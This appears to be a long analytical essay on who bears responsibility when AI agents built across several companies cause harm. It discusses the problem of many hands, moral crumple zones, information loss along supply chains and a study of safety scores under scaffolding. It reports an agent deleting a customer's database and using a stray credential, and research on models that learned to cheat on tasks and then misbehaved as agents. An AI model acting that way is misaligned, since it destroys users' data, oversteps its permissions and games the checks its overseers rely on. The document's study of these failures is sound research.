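The sceptics seem right that unpredictability alone rarely clears everyone of blame. The cases that survive their objections mostly involve several parties whose standards of care, taken together, leave some risks uncovered. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues on different grounds that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent. If this is right, autonomous machines have made an old problem more common without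 creating a fundamentally new one.

### Gaps that have nothing to do with blame

Most of this dispute is about blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability. They identify three other responsibility gaps, and showing that someone deserves blame would not necessarily close any of them.

A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their conduct to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis cannot give the patient the reasons for it. Companies also avoid sharing data and engineering knowledge with competitors and customers, and this secrecy can have the same effect as technical opacity. In the hotel case, Engine's staff might want to tell the stranded travellers what went wrong but not know themselves.

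Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a public body that can question and judge them. It suffers when governments hand their work to contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states whose private contractors could not or would not disclose why their welfare software had failed. Caseworkers, whom citizens could once question, had lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work is generally closed to public scrutiny.

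Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. There is a gap when the people who design or use a system are unaware of that duty, or are unable or insufficiently motivated to carry it out. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their bad effects is somebody else's job. Another is a soldier who knows that he must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but hasn't had the training to do so or can't resist pressure from his superiors.

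This last gap, in active responsibility, matters most for AI agents, and none of the sceptical arguments applies to it. Even if Tigard is right that we can always either find someone to blame or stop looking, an accident can still happen because nobody thought that testing the new model was their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think the gaps make each other worse. People who can reliably escape blame have less reason to be careful, so a gap in culpability may lead to a gap in active responsibility.

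They propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", in which the whole arrangement of people and machines should respond to the relevant human reasons and match what people are capable of. This does not settle whose reasons are relevant in a chain of companies, where the provider, the integrator and the deployer may want different things from the same agent.

Danaher argues, unusually, that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option violates a real obligation. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were too few ventilators. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with the guilt. A machine could take on the decision without suffering as a human delegate would. But we only get this benefit if we accept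 that no one bears the full burden of what the machine decides.

Danaher does not claim that all responsibility gaps are good, and his argument covers few of the accidents companies have with agents. Deleting a customer's database isn't tragic in his sense, because no obligation required it. Even when a machine allocates ventilators, somebody has to decide to use it and on what terms. A hospital could relieve its doctors of guilt this way and still know how the machine chooses between patients. But if it buys an agent from an integrator that bought the model elsewhere, the model provider's training decisions could determine how the agent weighs one patient against another without anyone at the hospital knowing.

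### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, people may still blame someone, often whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that in such cases an operator with only limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

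According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine testified that it produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she had got used to ignoring them. She therefore failed to notice when it was about to give an overdose, a mistake the designers had made very easy to make.

If a developer who approves an agent's commands all day clicks "approve" on one that deletes a database, the record will show that a human authorised it. He may have had only a few seconds and no way of telling what the command would delete. Human approval is a common recommendation, and Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* discusses the plea for a "human in the loop" as a precaution. But approval adds real responsibility only if the human has the time, information and authority to refuse; otherwise it mostly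 determines who gets the blame.

In 2004, Matthias considered a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He dismissed the suggestion that an expert should verify every result, arguing that if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Companies likewise buy agents largely to save people's time, so they have a standing reason to give the person who checks the agent very little time to do so.

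Companies can be crumple zones too. Because the deployer has the customers, it hears their complaints first and is the most visible target, however much the model or the scaffold contributed to the harm. Deployers may still be at fault, but how close they are to the victim is a poor measure of how much they controlled the cause.

Singhal describes the opposite case, in which the machine gets the blame. Saying that a model "went rogue" presents a failure of human judgement as an act of the machine and draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its limits and connected it to tools. Railway's chief executive did something like this when he called PocketOS's agent "rogue". Nissenbaum had already listed blaming the computer among her barriers to accountability, comparing it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A feature on AIhub similarly argues that appeals to a system's "autonomous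 nature" divert scrutiny from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

Singhal wants to trace responsibility further back than the companies in the chain, to the people who produced the model's data and ranked its answers. This correctly describes where a model's behaviour comes from, but it doesn't help assign blame. Someone whose old forum posts ended up in the training data had no say in how PocketOS used Claude. Singhal allows for this, saying people and institutions should be held responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, a standard that excludes nearly everyone who only supplied data.

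### Could the companies be responsible together?

If no company deserves blame by itself, perhaps the group does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh points out that "collective responsibility" can mean either that several agents each bear some responsibility, or that the collective is itself an agent and bears the responsibility. He considers the second meaning much more controversial.

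Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right. Their argument relies on the fact that an organisation can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors agree to release an AI agent if it has passed its tests and customers can stop it. Ana thinks it has passed but customers can't stop it. Ben thinks both conditions hold. Carla thinks customers can stop it but it hasn't passed. If the board votes on each condition separately, both win by two votes to one and the company releases the agent, although only Ben thinks it should. List and Pettit hold that a group with a procedure for forming its own judgements can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can assess the options and controls what it does.

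Holding the company responsible is a good answer to the problem of many hands inside one company. We can hold Railway responsible for its API without finding the engineer who should have added the delay. Thompson wants to keep individual responsibility as well, but points out that we don't have to settle whether an organisation is a moral agent before we fine or condemn it.

Group agency is a bad answer for the chain. Railway can decide to change its API, but Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway can't decide anything as a group. They have no board, common procedure or other way of forming a joint judgement, only contracts, which may not even connect every pair of them. A contract could in principle set up a joint committee with real authority over changes to the agent. That committee might then count as a group agent for those decisions, but an ordinary supply agreement doesn't go nearly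 that far.

Van de Poel and his co-authors have a category that fits the chain better, the "occasional collection". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is a set of agents who have no common aim but whom we can still reasonably expect to organise themselves to prevent harm. The case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, the agriculture ministry and the European Community. Although these parties were not one agent, van de Poel and his co-authors still ask how responsibility should be distributed among them.

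A good objection to treating such a collection as responsible in itself, made in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, is that a random collection has nothing beyond its members to bear the responsibility. The paper also notes that anyone who tried to cooperate and found the others unresponsive doesn't belong to the collection that failed to act. This seems right, and it puts an integrator that asked its provider for advance notice of updates and got no answer in a much better position than one that never asked.

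Danaher reports that List (2021) has also suggested treating some AI systems as similar to group agents, so that the systems themselves could bear a form of responsibility. In practice, this would do little for the stranded travellers unless the agent had money to pay them or could be made to change its behaviour. It could also help companies shift blame onto the agent.

Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) assigns responsibility without assuming a group agent. It deals with harms that arise from many actions that are each morally neutral, as in the hotel case. Floridi proposes that everyone in the network who was causally relevant to the harm should bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to exempt them. He models this partly on strict liability, the legal rule under which someone is liable for a harm without having been at fault.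 If everyone knows the rule in advance, each has a reason to press the others to be careful.

Floridi's proposal fits separate companies well, because it requires only a causal connection between them, but it includes too many of them. The cloud host, the payment company and the makers of free software inside the scaffold were all causally relevant to the hotel accident in some sense, and most could have done nothing about it. Reed and colleagues' objection to burdens beyond a party's control applies here too, so whether the proposal works depends on its exemptions. And if a company can be "responsible" without fault, the word no longer implies that the company deserves blame. The proposal is more convincing as a way to create incentives than as an account of who did wrong.

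Iris Marion Young's theory comes from a problem much like that of an AI supply chain. Clothing brands used to deny responsibility for conditions in sweatshops because they didn't own the factories. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young agrees that it is often wrong to blame everyone connected with such an injustice, since many only followed accepted rules. But she argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce it shares a responsibility to change the arrangements that cause it. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act with others. She wants this shared responsibility to supplement blame and legal liability, not replace them.

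Under Young's theory, the large model providers and platforms would bear the most responsibility for AI agents, because they have the power to change how the whole industry passes on warnings and tests updates. PocketOS, a small car-rental software company, would bear less, though its customers have a strong interest in change. The theory applies even without a group agent or proof of fault. Its weakness is that people can easily acknowledge a shared responsibility to improve things and then neglect it. As Thompson writes, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it".

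Thompson's own remedy is also forward-looking, but it gives particular people the job of monitoring an organisation's structure and changing it, or recommending changes, when they find a flaw. If they neglect this job, we know whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people contributed to it. These overseers must be independent enough to criticise the organisation and know it well enough to foresee problems. The two requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. Thompson also admits that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more people.

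An inquiry meant to prevent future harm should still examine who did what. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to assign individual blame. He argues that an inquiry must separate personal errors from structural defects before anyone can redesign the structure. After an accident involving an AI agent, that would mean finding out whether a person ignored a reasonable warning or the companies had never arranged for anyone to receive it.

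His overseers would suit a chain of companies better than a shared duty would. A government or a company can appoint its own overseers, but no one is in charge of a model provider, an integrator and a deployer together. The overseers' authority would have to come from a contract, a regulator or a customer big enough to insist on it.

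## How do safety duties get lost between companies?

When no one oversees a chain of companies, each company has to work out for itself which safety duties are its own. This is hard because companies can't see far along the chain, and their engineers learn to concentrate on one component. Some risks appear only when components work together, and suppliers change their components after everyone has finished testing. Even a company that sees a risk may expect another company to deal with it.

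### Limited sight along the chain

Suppose a travel company's agent books hotel rooms through a booking service, which gets its rooms from a wholesaler. The travel company has a contract with the booking service and may know the wholesaler's name. It probably doesn't know that the wholesaler now uses an AI model to write its room descriptions, so it never checks whether a room listed with two beds has two beds.

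A company in an algorithmic supply chain usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing beyond that. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the company's "accountability horizon". Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company can assess the risks reliably, because the companies that know the model are usually not the ones that know how it is used.

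An integrator that has never seen a model's training data can still test the finished agent on a copy of the booking system. But the integrator will only find the failures it thinks to look for, and the model provider may know of others.

*Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add to a model's system prompt, the standing instructions given before the user types anything, but can see only the instructions it wrote. This can hide conflicts even between companies that work together directly. For example, a deployer might tell its agent to get the customer's confirmation before cancelling a booking, while the integrator tells the agent not to ask customers for anything they have already said. The agent could then treat the original request as the confirmation. Both instructions are sensible, and neither company could find the conflict by reading only its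 own.

Agents can also add suppliers to the chain while they work. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that an agent may search for and choose an outside service that suits its task. The deployer can't vet a supplier it has never heard of. It could restrict the agent to a fixed list of services, but that would make the agent less useful.

Researchers outside the companies can also see only part of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used over 13,000 public documents to map the relationships between about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large model providers, because the search started from 36 of them. It could help a regulator see how many companies depend on one provider, but it would be much less useful to a travel company trying to find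 out who supplies its booking service's wholesaler.

### Claude and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

The American military used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that analyses satellite images, drone data and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, so Anthropic was the model provider, Palantir the integrator and the military the deployer. Maven may not count as an agent, since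 people decide whether to strike, but ownership of its parts is divided in the same way as an agent's.

More than three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Amodei could know this without knowing what happened in Minab, because the policy concerns the kind of use. But if Claude had, for example, summarised an old report as if it were current, Anthropic would need to know that to fix the model or warn its other customers. Military secrecy probably makes such facts harder to obtain than in a commercial chain.

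Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Erfan cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as its maker intended. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials, who named AI as only one of several factors.

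The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The public record doesn't establish whether Claude processed any information about the school, whether Maven proposed it as a target, or whose job it was to notice that the images were out of date. The strike is good evidence that a model provider can remain unaware of its model's part in a disaster, but not that the model caused one.

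### Engineers who see only their own part

Programmers like to divide software into self-contained modules, so that someone can use a module without knowing how it works inside. This saves a lot of effort, but it also encourages engineers to think of harm as something that happens in another module.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many accepted that their work could contribute to harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

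An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a translation demo from other people's components. He expected the next engineer to know about bias in the translations, and he believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". But engineers closer to the client also avoided such concerns. For example, the technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers, because he could then "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

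Some of the reasons were mundane. One engineer said he had no time allocated for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. At another company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he might be better placed to fill them in. Other teams gave the paperwork to contractors.

The same habits could affect an agent. An engineer might write a connector that lets agents send commands to a cloud host, and test that every command works, including the one that deletes a database. He leaves it to the connector's users to decide whether an agent should have that command. The integrator installs the whole connector because it is popular, and the deployer assumes that the integrator removed anything dangerous. Each of them does a competent job on one module, but none of them decides whether the agent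 should be able to delete a database.

We can't tell from twenty-seven interviews how common these attitudes are, and the interviews took place before companies used agents widely. They also show what engineers thought their jobs were, but don't link those beliefs to any accident. Still, it is striking that people at such different points in the chain all placed the responsibility elsewhere.

Widder and Nafus also found exceptions in their interviews, where concern for users or for a company's reputation could make engineers look beyond their own module. One team removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it too easy to adapt for recognising people. Another engineer wanted his employer to tell him where and why customers used his work.

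Widder and Nafus suggest three ways to build on this. Companies could attach a document to each component and add what they learn as it passes from one to the next. They could also write obligations into contracts and ask their suppliers harder questions. Or they could abandon modularity and build software together with the people it will affect. An example of the last approach is a patient intake form that took 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers, followed by six months of less frequent meetings. That may be worthwhile for a clinic, but a company that sells one agent to thousands of businesses couldn't do it for each of them. Better documents and harder questions are more realistic, although they work only if someone has the job of reading the documents and answers.

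### Risks that appear only in combination

Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a therapeutic reply. The employer then receives a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

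Every component may have done what its maker promised. The database found relevant messages, and a crisis detector can reasonably err on the side of caution. The harm comes from how their effects build up, which Neumann and Singh call a cascade. Testing each component alone would miss it. Reed and colleagues also note that such a risk may not appear until someone uses the system.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise account of how such risks stay hidden. It represents the supply chain as a graph in which each node is a model or dataset, and an arrow runs from each component to anything made from it. If a company knows about components only up to *m* steps upstream of its own, it can't see interactions between components further away.

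For example, an integrator might buy a model from one supplier and a second model from another to check the first one's actions. If both suppliers adapted the same base model, the two models may have the same blind spots, and the checker will tend to miss the mistakes it is meant to catch. The base model is two steps upstream, but the integrator sees only one step (*m* = 1), so it believes it has two independent safeguards. If *m* were 2, it would see that both models share a base.

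Hopkins and colleagues also argue that AI components become hard to separate once combined. After a company further trains somebody else's model on its own data, it is hard to tell which component caused a particular behaviour, and so who should repair it. Agents are partly an exception, because much of an agent is ordinary software. An investigator can remove a tool, restore an old instruction or swap the model, then rerun the task to see whether the fault disappears.

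### Changes after everyone has finished testing

Cobbe and colleagues note that providers of AI services reserve the right to change or withdraw them at will. Providers regularly update their models, and their customers may not notice or may lack the capacity to reassess the risks.

The duty to test an agent can lapse after launch without any company deciding to give it up. For example, a deployer tests an agent that handles refunds and finds that it always asks an employee about refunds above €500. No rule requires this; the model happens to be cautious. The provider then releases an update that makes the model more decisive, and the agent stops asking. The provider tested the new model, but not on this company's refunds. The integrator and the deployer changed nothing, so neither sees a reason to test again.

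Cobbe and colleagues make the argument in general terms and give no example of an accident caused by an update. But the mechanism requires only that a provider changes its model and a customer relies on behaviour the provider never promised.

Sometimes a company can't repair the damage from an upstream change even if it notices. Hopkins and colleagues call this dispersed control. A company builds its component from those it receives, for example by training a model further. Control is dispersed if there is at least one possible upstream change that the company can't reverse, whatever it does at its own step.

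The update made the refund agent less cautious, but the integrator can correct for this by adding a rule to the scaffold that blocks large refunds until an employee approves them. If the update also made the model worse at reading handwritten receipts, no scaffold rule would restore that ability, and the integrator would have to find another model or persuade the provider to keep the old one available. Requiring a company to retest after every update therefore achieves little if the company has no alternative to the new version.

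Hopkins and colleagues tested how much choices made upstream constrain companies downstream. They trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in photographs with land or water backgrounds. The models had to treat both backgrounds fairly, for instance by being equally likely to answer "water bird" for each. The researchers trained base models under fairness rules of various kinds and strengths, then further trained each model's final layer, as a downstream company might. They trained over 10,000 models in all.

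According to the study's mathematical analysis, a downstream company can undo the upstream fairness rule, but doing so compromises its other aims. In the experiment, the stronger the upstream rule, the more accuracy a downstream model had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream developer's choice of rule also affected this trade-off more than the downstream developer's choice did. Hopkins and colleagues stress that these results are not an argument against fairness rules, because they expect other upstream choices to have similar effects.

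These were small image classifiers, and the researchers let the downstream company change only the last layer. A company that retrained the whole model could presumably reverse more. But many integrators of agents can't change the model at all, only the software around it, so the result may understate how dependent they are on the provider.

### Information that degrades as companies pass it on

If companies can't see what happens elsewhere in the chain, an obvious remedy is for each to tell the next what it knows. In their other study, Hopkins and colleagues examine how well this works for explanations of a model's decisions.

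In their example, an employer uses an AI hiring tool and must explain its decisions to applicants. The tool relies on outside services to process résumés and recommendation letters. Each company can estimate how its own model's output changes when an input changes slightly, and it passes this estimate downstream. The maker of the hiring tool then multiplies the estimates. Suppose a year of experience adds 3 points to the résumé service's rating, and each of those points adds 2 to the final score. A year of experience then adds 6 to the final score. But if the résumé service wrongly reports 4 points instead of 3, the hiring tool's explanation gives 8 instead of 6, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 2.

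Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version of this for a chain of *d* models in a line. Let $e_d$ be the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and $e_1$ the error in the final explanation. Under their assumptions,

$$e_1 \le C^{d-1}e_d + K(1 + C + \dots + C^{d-2})$$

where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy each company's estimate is. If *C* is 2 and there are four models, the original error can grow eightfold, and the other companies' errors add up to 7*K*. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain if *C* is greater than 1. If *C* is below 1, the upstream error fades, though each company still adds some of its own.

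They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing the passed-along explanations with those of someone who could examine the whole system. The two agreed less as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. The passed-along explanations would also have misled applicants, who would have had to change more to reverse a rejection than if they had followed an explanation of the whole system.

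The result depends on downstream companies not testing the upstream models themselves. They could do so with hundreds or thousands of queries, but Hopkins and colleagues assume the cost would usually deter them. Agents also rarely come with numerical explanations of this sort. A warning such as "this model sometimes uses credentials it finds" doesn't lose accuracy by multiplication, although someone may shorten it, misread it or leave it out. So the theorem is a reason to doubt that information survives a long chain intact, but it doesn't show how much of a safety warning gets lost.

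### When everybody expects somebody else to check

Even without these obstacles, the duty might go undone. Suppose three companies know that an agent has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and any one of them can prevent it with a check that costs 2,000. The expected loss is 10,000, so a company that was sure nobody else would check should pay for the check.

Now suppose the company is 90% sure that one of the others will check. Its own check then matters only in the remaining 10% of cases. It saves an expected 1,000 but still costs 2,000, so the company sensibly skips it. If all three reason this way, nobody checks, leaving an expected loss of 10,000 that any one of them could have removed for 2,000.

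With these numbers, a company stops checking once it is more than 80% sure that another company will check. That much trust in a supplier with a good reputation isn't unusual. Each company's confidence may even be reasonable, since somebody usually did check in the past. Each of the four companies behind PocketOS's agent could have trusted the others' safeguards in a similar way.

The example assumes that each company counts the whole loss as its own. A company that expected to bear only a third of it would have even less reason to check.

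A company can avoid this problem by asking the others whether they are doing the check. If it is 90% sure that one of them is, it faces an expected loss of 1,000 by doing nothing. With a truthful answer, it would pay for the check only in the 10% of cases where nobody else was doing it, at an expected cost of 200. The answer is therefore worth up to 800, far more than the cost of sending an email. But a company can only ask the companies it knows about, and one that is already 90% sure may not think to ask.

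## Does a model that tested as safe stay safe inside another company's agent?

Large model providers publish safety scores, so a company that trusts its supplier to check the model has some evidence to rely on. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that testers put directly to the model. In a booking agent, a traveller's question reaches the model through a scaffold, the software built around it. The scaffold adds the integrator's instructions, and it may also split the request into parts or have a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer.

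*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models' safety scores hold up inside a scaffold by putting the same questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scoring 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, which split up the questions, lowered it by 7.3 points. An integrator can't rely on these averages, because the effect varied widely between models.

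### Four ways of asking the same question

The models were Claude Opus 4.6 (the one in the PocketOS accident), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, all in their February 2026 versions. Each benchmark has its own idea of a safe answer:

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe | Safe answers when asked directly | Change when the scaffold split the question |
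|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The correct answer, or "unknown" where only a stereotype would supply one | 90.8% | about −8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer, not a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Not siding with the user's stated opinions | 33.8% | +0.4 points |

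The simplest scaffold, ReAct, runs the model in a loop of up to five rounds. In each round, the model reasons, can use a tool and reads the result. The critic scaffold gives the model's first answer to a second copy of the model, with instructions to look for bias, flattery and errors. The first copy can then revise its answer once. Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model each answer one sub-question without access to the others, and a final call combines the answers.

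The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with direct use, map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions. Before collecting data, Gringras had set a margin of 2 percentage points for calling a scaffold equivalent to direct use, and ReAct and the critic both fell within it.

### The missing answer options

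Part of the map-reduce drop occurred because the model usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, and three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras logged what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them the question arrived with answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions still had any.

Suppose a passage says that a nurse and a builder were waiting for a bus. The question is which of them was bad at maths, and the options are the nurse, the builder and "cannot be determined". If one model call contains only "Which of the two is more likely to be bad at maths?", the correct option, "cannot be determined", is missing, and the model may well guess. The final call includes the original options, but it also includes the confident wrong answer from the earlier call.

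To see how much of the drop came from the missing options, Gringras reran 200 questions on five models, adding the options to every sub-question with a note to consider them. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, about two-thirds for DeepSeek and Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Some of the recovery may be due to the note. For most of the models, something besides the missing options must also have contributed to the drop.

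A scaffold that loses answer options in a multiple-choice test could also lose important details of a real request, so the drop may not be just a quirk of the test. A traveller might ask an agent to cancel three rooms unless the fee is over €50. If the scaffold splits this into "find the booking" and "cancel three rooms", it loses the condition about the fee. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, but an integrator could easily check for it by logging what each call receives, as Gringras did.

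The form of a question affects the score even when the model sees the whole question. On matched questions, the models resisted sycophancy 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% of the time in free-text form. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key and another model judged the free-text ones. But agents mostly work in free text, so a multiple-choice score can be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour even without a scaffold.

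### Why the averages mislead

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce moved two models in opposite directions. Opus resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly but only 32.2% under map-reduce, a loss of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions, a gain of 18.8. The other three models in this comparison moved by less than 5 points. The average score rose by just 0.4 points, so an integrator that read only the average would wrongly conclude that map-reduce doesn't affect sycophancy in Opus or Llama 4.

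Gringras's tentative explanation is that Opus may have passed on the pressure to agree when it split a question into sub-questions. About half of its sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted sycophancy in 18.7% of those cases and 46.0% of the others. Llama 4 mentioned such details about half as often. But Gringras looked for these correlations after seeing the results, and the questions that led Opus to mention them may have been harder.

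An average can also hide a decline on one measure within a single model. Llama 4's overall score rose by 0.9 points under map-reduce, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Most integrators would care far more about the refusals. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, and this example supports that conclusion.

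The critic also lowered accuracy on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, from 84.9% to 67.9%, a drop that isn't visible in the average. This happened because a model told to look for bias may say "unknown" even when the facts are plain. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review. A mild review moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. An insistent search for bias lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. An insistent search for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. So a sentence in the integrator's instructions can matter more than the number of steps in the scaffold, and the same kind of sentence can raise scores on one task and lower them on another.

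An integrator also can't judge a scaffold's effect by its name, because two scaffolds with the same name can affect a model differently. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has its own version of map-reduce, in which every call also sees the original question. On the same 50 questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points in LangChain's version and by 28 in Gringras's. The sample is small, but the difference amounts to 12 questions.

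### How far the study goes

Gringras is the study's only author, and he built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. This could have favoured Opus through many small choices about prompts and scoring. The map-reduce drop is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded, so the main result holds, but Gringras says an independent team should repeat the work with software built using a different model.

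Scoring methods can also distort the results of this kind of research. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras later found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, keyword searching gave a rate of 39.3% for intermediate calls leaking information, whereas a model acting as judge gave 4.4%. The central map-reduce result is more robust, as it held in all 18 of his main analyses.

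The models only answered questions, which is the most serious limitation for anyone interested in agents. The tools in the ReAct scaffold were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used one in only about a quarter of the runs. The tiny effect of ReAct is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can make payments or delete files. Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database, had the highest score when asked directly among the five models tested on all four benchmarks. PocketOS could not have told from its answers about stereotypes and misconceptions whether it would use a stray token.

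The study makes a good case for testing each combination of model and scaffold. It doesn't support the broader claim that scaffolds make models unsafe, because two of the three barely changed the average and map-reduce improved some scores.

### Agents that can act

Gringras summarises several results from other researchers' tests of agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models through the 2,000 test cases in Agent-SafetyBench, and no model behaved safely in more than 60% of the cases. Vijayvargiya and colleagues set up realistic agents and found that they behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of the scenarios that gave them an opportunity to do so.

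These figures are alarming, but they don't measure how often agents cause harm at work, because the researchers chose situations in which something could go wrong. The models tested are also older than today's. A high failure rate for an agent doesn't show that the scaffold caused the failures, since the same model might have failed just as often without one.

Yin and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They tested agents on 750 tasks in physical settings, like those a robot might face, and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. Gringras, by contrast, found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in his results. The results may differ because there are more ways for a scaffold to prevent or cause harm when the agent can act. Rosser and Foerster showed that scaffolds can improve safety. They used an automated search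 to design scaffolds with several agents and reported a 79.4% improvement.

Safety training can also fail to carry over to agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. After further safety training, the models still misbehaved when they moved from conversations to work as agents. A provider that tested such a model only in conversation could have published a high safety score in good faith.

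### Who tests the finished agent?

The provider can't test every agent that other companies will build on its model. The integrator is the obvious one to do it, because it has the whole agent, but integrators publish little about such tests. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, found that as of 31 December 2025, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

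Those four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all train their own models. No company in the Index that had built an agent on another company's model had published a safety evaluation of that agent. This may be partly because the big model providers have larger safety teams and face more public scrutiny.

Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with information about the model, and publish little or nothing about the agent built on it. He is criticizing what they publish, and they may do more in private. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They write "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they could confirm that something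 didn't exist. They also looked only at the agent, so a company got no credit for pointing to its model provider's tests, which seems fair given Gringras's results.

An unpublished test can still make an agent safer. But unless integrators share their results privately, a deployer choosing between two agents can't tell one that was tested thoroughly from one that wasn't tested at all.

Each customer can also give a business agent different instructions, tools and data. The integrator can test only a sample of the versions its customers will create, so deployers have to do some of the testing. According to the University of Cambridge, 63% of the safety information the researchers looked for was missing for business agents, compared with 43% for chat agents.

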